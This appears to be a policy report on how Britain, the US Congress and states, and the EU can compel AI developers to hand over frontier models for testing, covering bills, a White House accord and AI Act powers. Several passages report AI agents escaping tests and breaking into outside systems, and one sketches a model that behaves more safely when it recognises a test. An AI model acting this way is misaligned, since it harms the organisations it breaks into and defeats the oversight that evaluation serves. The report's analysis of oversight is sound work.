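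Britain's dispute with Apple is a closer guide to how a large company might respond. In January 2025 the Home Office secretly ordered Apple to provide a way into its most strongly encrypted cloud backups. Apple instead withdrew that protection from new British users the next month, and it challenged the order. In August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but by October the Home Office had reportedly issued a narrower order covering only British users. Apple stayed in the British market, and the US government took its side. An order to test a model should be easier to defend because it would threaten customers' privacy much less, but the White House has already objected to British testing that was voluntary.

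A British law would have been most useful against pressure like Washington's request in September, because Anthropic could have replied that British law required it to give AISI the model. It would have been much less useful against an export order like the one in June. If Anthropic needed an American licence to share a model with any foreigner, it could not obey Britain without risking criminal penalties at home. The White House could respond to a British law by replacing its requests with such orders.

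A legal duty that applied only to models sold in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. To cover it, Parliament would have to require any company selling AI in Britain to submit all its frontier models, including those it does not sell there. This would give AISI the access it lacked in September, but also give companies more reason to leave and the US government more reason to object.

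Ministers could also ask Washington to let AISI and CAISI test new models at the same time, as the two institutes have done before. Joint testing would remove the wait for an American review, which was the reason the White House gave for its request. Britain could arrange this without passing a law, but it would have no legal remedy if a later administration ended the arrangement.

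## Why has Congress not made testing compulsory?

Congress is better placed than Parliament to make a testing law work, because most leading developers are American and could not avoid the law by staying out of the market. Members of both parties have proposed such laws, but by early December 2026 Congress had passed none, and CAISI still depended on voluntary agreements. President Trump opposes new federal rules, and the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, has not promised any. Senators who want a law disagree about who should be able to stop a model and whether to cancel the states' AI laws.

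### What the main bills would require

A testing law has to specify which models it covers, who tests them, what the company must hand over, what happens after a bad result, and what the penalty is for refusing. The main bills differ on all five points.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in the Senate in September 2025. It would bar companies from releasing an advanced model without taking part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Officials could ask for the model's source code, training data and weights. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. That is a fair description of what happens after a test, because officials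 would only report their findings and recommend safeguards, and a company that had cooperated could still release a model that did badly. But the bill would give officials extensive access, more than AISI or CAISI is publicly known to receive.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposed the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* in July. Developers would have to give the NSA each frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then offer security guidance, which the developer would not have to follow. A developer that released a model without giving the NSA access would have seven days after a warning to withdraw the model and hand it over.

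Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, drafted the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the House the same month. It would require the largest developers to hire private verifiers licensed by the Commerce Department. At least every six months, a verifier would report on how well the company was controlling catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Officials could see the full report and order extra assessments at any time, but the verifier would not have to test each model before release.

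| | Hawley–Blumenthal | Warner (July) | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Any that do well at seriously dangerous tasks | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, with verifiers only for the largest developers |
| Who tests | Energy Department | NSA | Licensed private verifiers |
| Access owed | Code, training data and weights on request | Model and weights, 21 days before release | Records, staff and systems the verifier reasonably needs |
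| After a bad result | Report and recommendations | Guidance the company can ignore | Recommended fixes, or an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| Fine for refusing | At least $1 million a day | At least $100,000 a day | Up to $1 million a day |

With a threshold based on computing power, a company knows in advance whether the law covers its model. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. A dangerous model could therefore fall outside the law. Warner's definition is more closely tied to the danger, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it qualifies, and a company that doesn't want its model tested can argue that the model doesn't qualify.

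The fines would also take different shares of a company's revenue. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for developers with revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day. At that threshold, Warner's minimum fine would take about 2% of daily revenue, while a fine of $1 million a day would take about 22%. A company might gladly pay the smaller fine to launch three weeks before a rival. The FRONTIER Act would also let the attorney general ask a court to order the company to comply, and a company can't simply budget for a court order as it can for a fine.

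The same bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeyed could be liable for up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could face ten years in prison. The first order would lapse within 45 days. The company could demand a hearing and see the government's evidence, which Lutnick did not give Anthropic in June. But until the secretary made the first order final, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds, so a company could lose a model for longer than Anthropic lost Fable 5 before a judge looked at the decision.

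Officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. That would rule out another export order for that reason. Officials might still justify one on other grounds, such as the foreign spying that Lutnick cited.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, proposed a different emergency power in their AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to be able to slow or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Emergency powers are a poor substitute for testing because officials can't use them until they know a model is dangerous.

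Congress could also write CAISI into law. CAISI exists at the discretion of the Commerce Department, which has already changed the agency's name and mission once. The Future of AI Innovation Act, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved in 2024, would have given CAISI's predecessor a permanent legal basis but kept testing voluntary. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, opens with a subtitle on CAISI. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder to abolish and its budget easier to defend, but companies would not have to supply models unless Congress also required it.

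### The bill that one senator stopped

In September 2026, the most likely route to a law was a bill that nobody had yet introduced. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was negotiating it with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. According to sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), it was the only viable option before 2027. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would give AI companies a duty of care, override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

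The negotiators soon disagreed over how far to go. Meanwhile, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By 29 September the talks between Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

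Warner tried to get around the deadlock that day by asking for unanimous consent to pass another of his bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Under this procedure, the Senate passes a bill at once, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. Cruz objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

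According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards under the bill. Developers would have had to give the board new frontier models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place, and report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in imminent danger.

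Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also said federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". His complaint about haste was reasonable, because the bill did not yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to pass it without a debate. It would have been more persuasive if Cruz's own negotiations had been making progress.

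Despite the objection, Warner could still take the bill through a committee and a full vote. But Cruz chairs the committee that would normally handle it, and opponents in the Senate can usually delay a bill until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The House would then have to pass it as well. Johnson told reporters the same day that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel", but he did not commit to any legislation. According to Duball, he also said that technological change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

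### The White House accord

Johnson was speaking after a lunch at the White House, where Trump and technology executives had agreed on a voluntary alternative. Six companies signed it: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (which is part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but Amazon is not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that each company should set up:

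- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, and that keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and sees that the company fixes what they find

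These commitments provide for checks by the company itself and by an outside auditor that reports to its board. They give government testers no new access. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026).

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It contains no penalty for a company that ignores it, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", and Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start".

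The accord gave opponents of a law something to cite. When reporters asked about legislation, Johnson praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its internal and external reviews. Economists who modelled pollution agreements predicted this effect: a modest early promise can make a campaign for a stricter law seem less worthwhile. The accord did not cause Cruz's objection, however. His talks with Klobuchar had stalled before the lunch, and Warner made his request before the White House released the text.

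### How officials tightened the accord in December

The accord originally had no deadlines. Nine weeks later, Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed on deadlines with them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice chair. The White House published the deadlines on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

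| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its safety team, choose an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for building technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those safeguards, and try to convene the board committee to check progress |

Officials made a voluntary agreement stricter without passing a law or, as far as is publicly known, threatening one. The promise to hire an auditor now has a deadline, so outsiders can check whether a company has done so by the end of the year. The change was also quicker than in the chemical industry, which took 16 years to add compulsory outside certification to Responsible Care.

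The companies probably agreed to set dates because doing so required little of them. They had already publicly promised the auditors and safety teams, so refusing to give dates would have looked bad. They also knew that the Commerce Department could restrict a model through export controls. A request for something new, such as access to training records, would be a much harder test of what the task force can get by asking.

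Nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. Each company chooses its own auditor and writes its own minimum standards, so a company with weak standards could pass. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and missing a deadline carries no penalty. The accord gives an auditor no authority to delay a release, even after finding a serious fault.

### What California and New York require

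Two states have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has not. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the day they release it. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

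Under SB 53, a company that publishes safety documents late, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, could now face a fine. The law also makes some voluntary promises enforceable. If a company writes in its framework that outsiders will test every model before launch, it can face a penalty for skipping the test. But it can remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. It overlaps with California's law, according to Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards*. Large developers will have to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The fine is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The tougher bill that legislators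 passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislative leaders agreed to amend it.

Neither law compels a company to let government testers use its model or examine its weights. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators, but the developer could lawfully answer that it used none. Both states can punish a company for publishing nothing or for making false statements about risk, but neither law gives state officials the right to repeat a company's test if they doubt the results. In September 2026, California became the first state to pass a law on audit standards, according to The News International.

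### The effort to override state law

Cruz and the Trump administration have spent two years trying to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 Cruz championed a ten-year ban in Trump's budget bill on enforcing state AI laws. Lutnick argued that ending "the chaos of 50 different state laws" was a matter of national security. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, objected that Congress should not block the states until it had passed its own protections, according to StateScoop. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

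Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed an executive order that threatened to withhold some federal funds from states whose AI laws the administration considers too burdensome. It also told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. According to Maui Now, the White House said its approach could succeed only if it applied uniformly across the country. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 stayed in force. The office of Sen. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, announced a bill by him and other senators to cancel the order.

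Under Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, companies would accept federal verification, and in exchange states would lose the power to impose new duties on developers over transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. This explicitly includes any state requirement to provide access to a model, its weights, its training data or its source code for an assessment. States could still pass general laws, protect children and set conditions for the AI they buy. Lawyers would probably argue over whether the word "new" spares duties that SB 53 already imposes.

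If Congress overrode state rules without adding federal duties, companies would have less to fear from refusing a request. They would no longer face the existing state fines, and no state legislature could require testing. The executive order has a similar but weaker effect, because a state that might lose federal money has a reason not to pass a stricter law.

Combining compulsory testing with an override of state laws could make a federal law more likely. A company that faces different rules in several states has a reason to support a single national rule, and Cruz has said that federal standards must deal with the patchwork of state laws. Supporters of testing can therefore offer an override in exchange for support. But that offer loses them votes among members who want to protect state powers, and Congress has not yet found a version that both groups will accept.

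### Who wants a law, and who doesn't

Supporters of the accord think the industry can regulate itself. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered. Trump told reporters that frontier models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into" them. That complexity is a good reason for Congress not to write detailed technical tests into a statute, but a weak reason to oppose testing by outsiders, because the accord itself depends on outside auditors who understand the models.

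Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when safety costs them money. Schatz, who co-sponsored the bill that Cruz blocked, asked whether companies heading for the largest stock market launches in history would put safety ahead of their share price. Alex Pascal, the executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers could reduce the risks.

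David Sacks, Trump's adviser, answered that existing security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done. The advocates have the better argument on testing, because a lawsuit over a cyberattack can compensate the victims but can't help officials find out, before a model is released, what it can do.

After signing the accord, Amodei proposed a law in his November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing for frontier developers, with evaluators working inside their laboratories. It would let the government block risky training, and would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan would give officials more power than the Hawley–Blumenthal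 bill, which would let a company release a model after a bad test.

Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often by making them too expensive for smaller competitors. Anthropic could gain from such rules because it already has safety staff and experience with government testers, which a newcomer would have to pay for. The risk depends on how Congress writes the law. The FRONTIER Act requires verifiers only for developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, which would exempt almost every start-up. Sacks's warning applies more to the choice of tests, because officials who rely on the leading companies for technical advice may adopt tests those companies already pass.

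## What can the European Union compel companies to hand over?

The European Union has the kind of testing law that Congress has not passed. Under the AI Act, which EU legislators adopted in 2024, the European Commission can make the developer of a powerful model supply documents, let the model be evaluated, including its weights and source code, and withdraw it from sale. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for refusing. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026. By 6 December it had publicly used only the mildest of them, a request for information.

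The powers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The act adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission's AI Office enforces all these duties, including against companies based outside the EU.

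### From a document request to a fine

The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus package amended other parts of the act but left the enforcement powers over general-purpose models unchanged.

Officials would normally begin with Article 91, which lets the Commission request the documents the act requires a developer to keep, plus any other information it needs to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Officials don't need to show that the company has done anything wrong. The company can object that a question has nothing to do with compliance. It may also have a right not to incriminate itself. In *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case, the EU's Court of Justice held that the Commission can demand facts but can't make a company admit to breaking the law.

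Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. In a risk investigation, it doesn't have to ask for documents first. A panel of independent scientists can prompt a risk investigation by sending the Commission an alert, which needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

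Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces, which let software send a model questions, and through other technical means, "including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, access may also include the model's weights, the computers that host it, the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs, and everything the company's own employees can reach. The company may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make it switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers did. Britain had to negotiate for tests without such logging in 2023, and it never got the weights.

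The Commission must specify in its decision which components it wants, the conditions of access and the deadline, and the access must be "appropriate to the objectives" of the evaluation. A company can therefore argue that officials could answer their question without its code. It can also ask for more time, or object that an outside expert lacks independence. When appointing experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must have adequate security and keep what they see confidential.

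Article 93 gives the Commission power over the model itself. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with the duties on documentation, copyright and, for foreign developers, having a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

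The article's term for these is "requests", but a company that ignores one can be fined. A company can avoid a dispute by voluntarily offering commitments, which the Commission can then make legally binding on that company without a new statute.

The listed compliance measures do not cover the separate duties for models with systemic risk, such as the duty to test them. If a company refused to run a new safety test, the Commission's clearer options would be to run its own test of the model or fine the company for neglecting its duty.

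The 2026 rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have initial evidence of an infringement, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the act protects. This power is the closest European equivalent to the American export order of June 2026. A company might challenge it by arguing that the act's articles on enforcement don't mention interim measures, and that the Commission can't give itself a new power through procedural rules.

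Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. Before fining a company, the Commission must find that it acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its answer. Refusing access is an offence even if the model turns out to be safe. The same maximum applies to every offence under Article 101, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower limit of 1% for refusing information or access.

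### Meta, xAI and the code of practice

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and commits their developers to bring in independent outside evaluators in most cases. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign are still bound by the act and must find another way to show the Commission that they comply.

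Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused on 18 July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. At the end of July, xAI agreed to sign only the safety and security chapter. It called other parts of the act and code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright rules an overreach.

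Kaplan complains that the code goes beyond the act, but that is partly a reason for the code to be voluntary. For example, the act requires a developer to test its model but doesn't specify when outsiders must take part. Meta can propose a different method, though it can be less sure that the Commission will accept it than if it followed the code.

As far as is publicly known, neither company has been fined, restricted or formally investigated under the AI Act for refusing. Christoph points to Commission guidelines under which non-signatories can expect more requests for information and must provide more detail. The Commission sent the first requests in August 2026 without naming the recipients, and Meta did not immediately answer a reporter who asked whether it was one of them. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into how X had introduced xAI's chatbot, Grok, but this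 was under the Digital Services Act and concerned sexualised fake images.

Timing has also helped, since models on the market before 2 August 2025 do not face full enforcement until August 2027, according to PPC Land. The delay covers Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 4, but not the models either company has released since.

Signing the code has not spared companies from scrutiny. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and they were the first two developers publicly linked to an inquiry. Signing may help a company only when the Commission sets a fine, because the Commission has to take into account the commitments the company made in the code. Refusing to sign seems to have done Meta little harm so far, but the Commission has had its powers for only four months.

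### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission's enforcement powers began to help it before they took effect. In the spring of 2026 it wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which AISI had received in April. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesperson replied that once enforcement started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". Anthropic agreed to share the model in June, after months of requests, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

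That sequence fits the theory that a backstop power makes companies more cooperative. It isn't proof, because Anthropic was also preparing to sell a similarly capable model to the public that month. OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model without a comparable public dispute.

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had escaped from tests. An OpenAI agent had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organisations. The Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

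Officials sent their first formal requests in the last week of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions about:

- how they protect their models from theft, whether by people or by AI
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations
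- how they monitor the use of models after release

She said the Commission had not needed to ask every developer because it had been in close contact with some of them for months. It separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv reports that if a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

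Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic public. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays Euronews' finding that both companies had first handed over documents voluntarily, and that the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The office could demand a better answer without the companies' consent, a power that many governments want.

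On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

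### Does the act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The companies' best defence may be that the act did not apply to the tests. Article 2(8), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes research, testing and development on an AI model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Another exemption covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. Both are meant to let researchers experiment without satisfying a regulator first.

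The exclusion for testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. An agent that breaks into a real company has affected the real world, but the act defines real-world testing as something a developer does outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data. A developer could therefore argue that it had planned a simulation and never meant to test anything on the company.

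The Commission has a better argument if the escaped model was already on the market. The exclusion should not apply then, because it covers only work done before a model reaches the market. It may also not apply if the company was using the model internally for ordinary work. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, argues that the act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, but that earlier experiments and training remain outside it.

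The act also requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model, as well as its sale and use. This suggests that a company's conduct during development can breach the act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the act, according to an earlier Euractiv report, though a company may do that as a precaution.

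The Commission therefore has good grounds to ask questions, because it can't work out whether the exclusion applies without knowing which model escaped and what the company was using it for. A fine over an unreleased model would be much harder to defend. The exclusion also makes the act less useful for pre-deployment testing. The Next Web says the Commission can evaluate models before their release in the region, but a developer could contest such an evaluation if it had not yet put the model on the market anywhere. Some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the EU should amend the act to cover models still in testing.

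### A refused request for source code

Suppose a developer with annual turnover of €20 billion sells a model in the EU. Officials suspect that it behaves more safely when it recognises a test, and the company's documents don't explain why. They ask for the source code used to train and run it, and the company declines. (The company is invented, but the steps come from the act and the 2026 rules.)

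| Stage | What the Commission does | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the demand | Finds the documents insufficient, consults the AI Board and may hold talks | Offer less, such as a longer test through a programming interface |
| Access decision | Gives its legal basis and reasons, names the code it wants, and sets a deadline | Ask for more time, object to the experts, or challenge the decision in court |
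| After the deadline | Opens proceedings and sends preliminary findings | See the evidence and reply, with at least 21 days and at most 50 pages |
| Fine | Finds the refusal intentional or negligent and sets an amount of up to €600 million | Ask the court to cancel or reduce the fine, which it can also increase |

The company's most promising objection is proportionality, since officials may not need the code if they could learn what they need by testing the weights. Officials would answer that the code can reveal whether the training rewarded good behaviour only in tests, which is hard to establish from outside. An objection based on trade secrets is weaker, because the act expressly allows access to source code and the rules require testers to protect it.

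The company would have about two months to challenge the access decision in the EU's General Court. A lawsuit does not automatically suspend the decision. To get a suspension, the company would also have to persuade a judge that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the ruling. It might succeed, since a later ruling could not undo the disclosure. If it failed, it would have to choose between showing the code and risking a fine.

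The Commission would have little trouble proving intent if a company openly refused. A company that supplied only part of its code, or code that testers couldn't run, would be harder to punish, because the Commission would have to show that the missing parts mattered and that the company was at least negligent.

The rules set no deadline for the Commission's decision, but it can impose a fine only within five years of the end of the conduct. Each formal request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court. The Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act two years after opening proceedings. A case about a simple refusal should take less time, but the company could easily replace the model before paying anything.

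A company that valued its code at more than €600 million might prefer to pay the fine. The Commission could then demand the code again, but it may not be able to fine the company for each day it refuses, as the main American bills would, because Article 101 refers to periodic penalty payments without clearly authorising them.

The refusal would also stop officials from completing the evaluation they need before they can order measures to reduce a risk. They could still try to restrict or withdraw the model, because Article 93 does not explicitly require an evaluation for that. The company would object that withholding its code doesn't prove the model is dangerous, and a court might well agree. Unless officials had other evidence of danger, a fine would be more likely than a ban.

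### Staff, delayed releases and American pressure

The Commission needs staff who can use the access it demands. Before the Commission's powers took effect, only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, though its powers are much weaker. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

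Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was expanding as enforcement began, but in October *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) described continuing criticism of its pace and resources. Outside experts can fill some of the gap, but few people know how to assess a frontier model, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. A team that can't interpret millions of lines of code gains little from a right to see them, and will find its demands harder to justify in court.

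Companies can also keep a model out of Europe. The act applies to developers that place models on the EU market, so the Commission would probably have had no authority over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to American organisations. Meta's licence for its open-weight Llama 4 models already bars companies based in the EU from using the multimodal versions, which handle images as well as text. But Meta first took this approach in 2024, when its dispute with European regulators was mainly about privacy.

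There is little evidence so far that the enforcement powers have delayed releases. Europe's wait for Mythos is weak evidence of such a delay, because Anthropic was restricting that model almost everywhere. A company is more likely to hold back one product for a few months than to leave such a large market.

American pressure could affect whether the Commission uses its stronger powers. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a competition law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission still sent its first AI Act requests the following month, and Virkkunen has said it will keep enforcing the rules. But a request for information places little burden on an American company. The Commission does not yet know how Washington would react to an AI Act fine of several hundred million euros, or to a decision to take an American model off the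 European market.

A demand for model weights could cause a more direct conflict, because the US Commerce Department could use export controls to stop a company from complying. The Commission could instead accept tests run on the company's own computers in the United States, but the company might still need a licence to give European officials access to the weights.

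## What happens to an agreement when the people behind it change?

When a European commissioner leaves office, the next one inherits the AI Act's powers, and companies still owe the same duties. A voluntary agreement leaves successors with much less power. A new minister can lose interest in it, and a company can rewrite its own promises without asking anyone. The best evidence of what lasts comes from the United States, which has changed presidents once and reversed its approach to AI twice since 2023.

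### What survived the change of president

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI models report to the government. Trump rescinded it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, as the Congressional Research Service records. The reporting duty ended with the order. Congress had given presidents the power to demand such reports but had never required them itself.

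Commerce officials had tried to give the duty a firmer basis. In September 2024 they proposed a regulation, available on the government site govinfo, that would also have made companies report the location and total power of their large computing clusters. They had not finished it when Biden left office.

A finished regulation might not have lasted much longer. In January 2025 the same department published a rule controlling exports of advanced chips and some models' weights. The new administration announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with parts of it. Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that export officials already had instructions not to enforce it.

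The voluntary testing programme lasted longer. The Commerce Department had set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST, which has its own statute and budget, so cancelling Biden's order did not abolish the institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. But he kept the testing and the voluntary agreements with developers.

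MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, credits support from both parties, industry groups and the public. The agreements also suited the new administration's aims because they cost little, they concerned national security, and the companies had already consented. Trump left Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security in place until he replaced it on 5 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026).

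Nobody formally withdrew the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. They have not expired either, because no federal regulation has replaced them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) still counts them among the arrangements operating in 2026. In March 2025 Anthropic removed a page about them from its website, then said it remained committed to them. No government agency is publicly checking whether any signatory remains committed.

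| Arrangement | What it rested on | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report on powerful models (2023) | A president's order | Ended in January 2025 |
| White House commitments (2023) | Companies' promises | Never formally withdrawn, but nobody enforces them |
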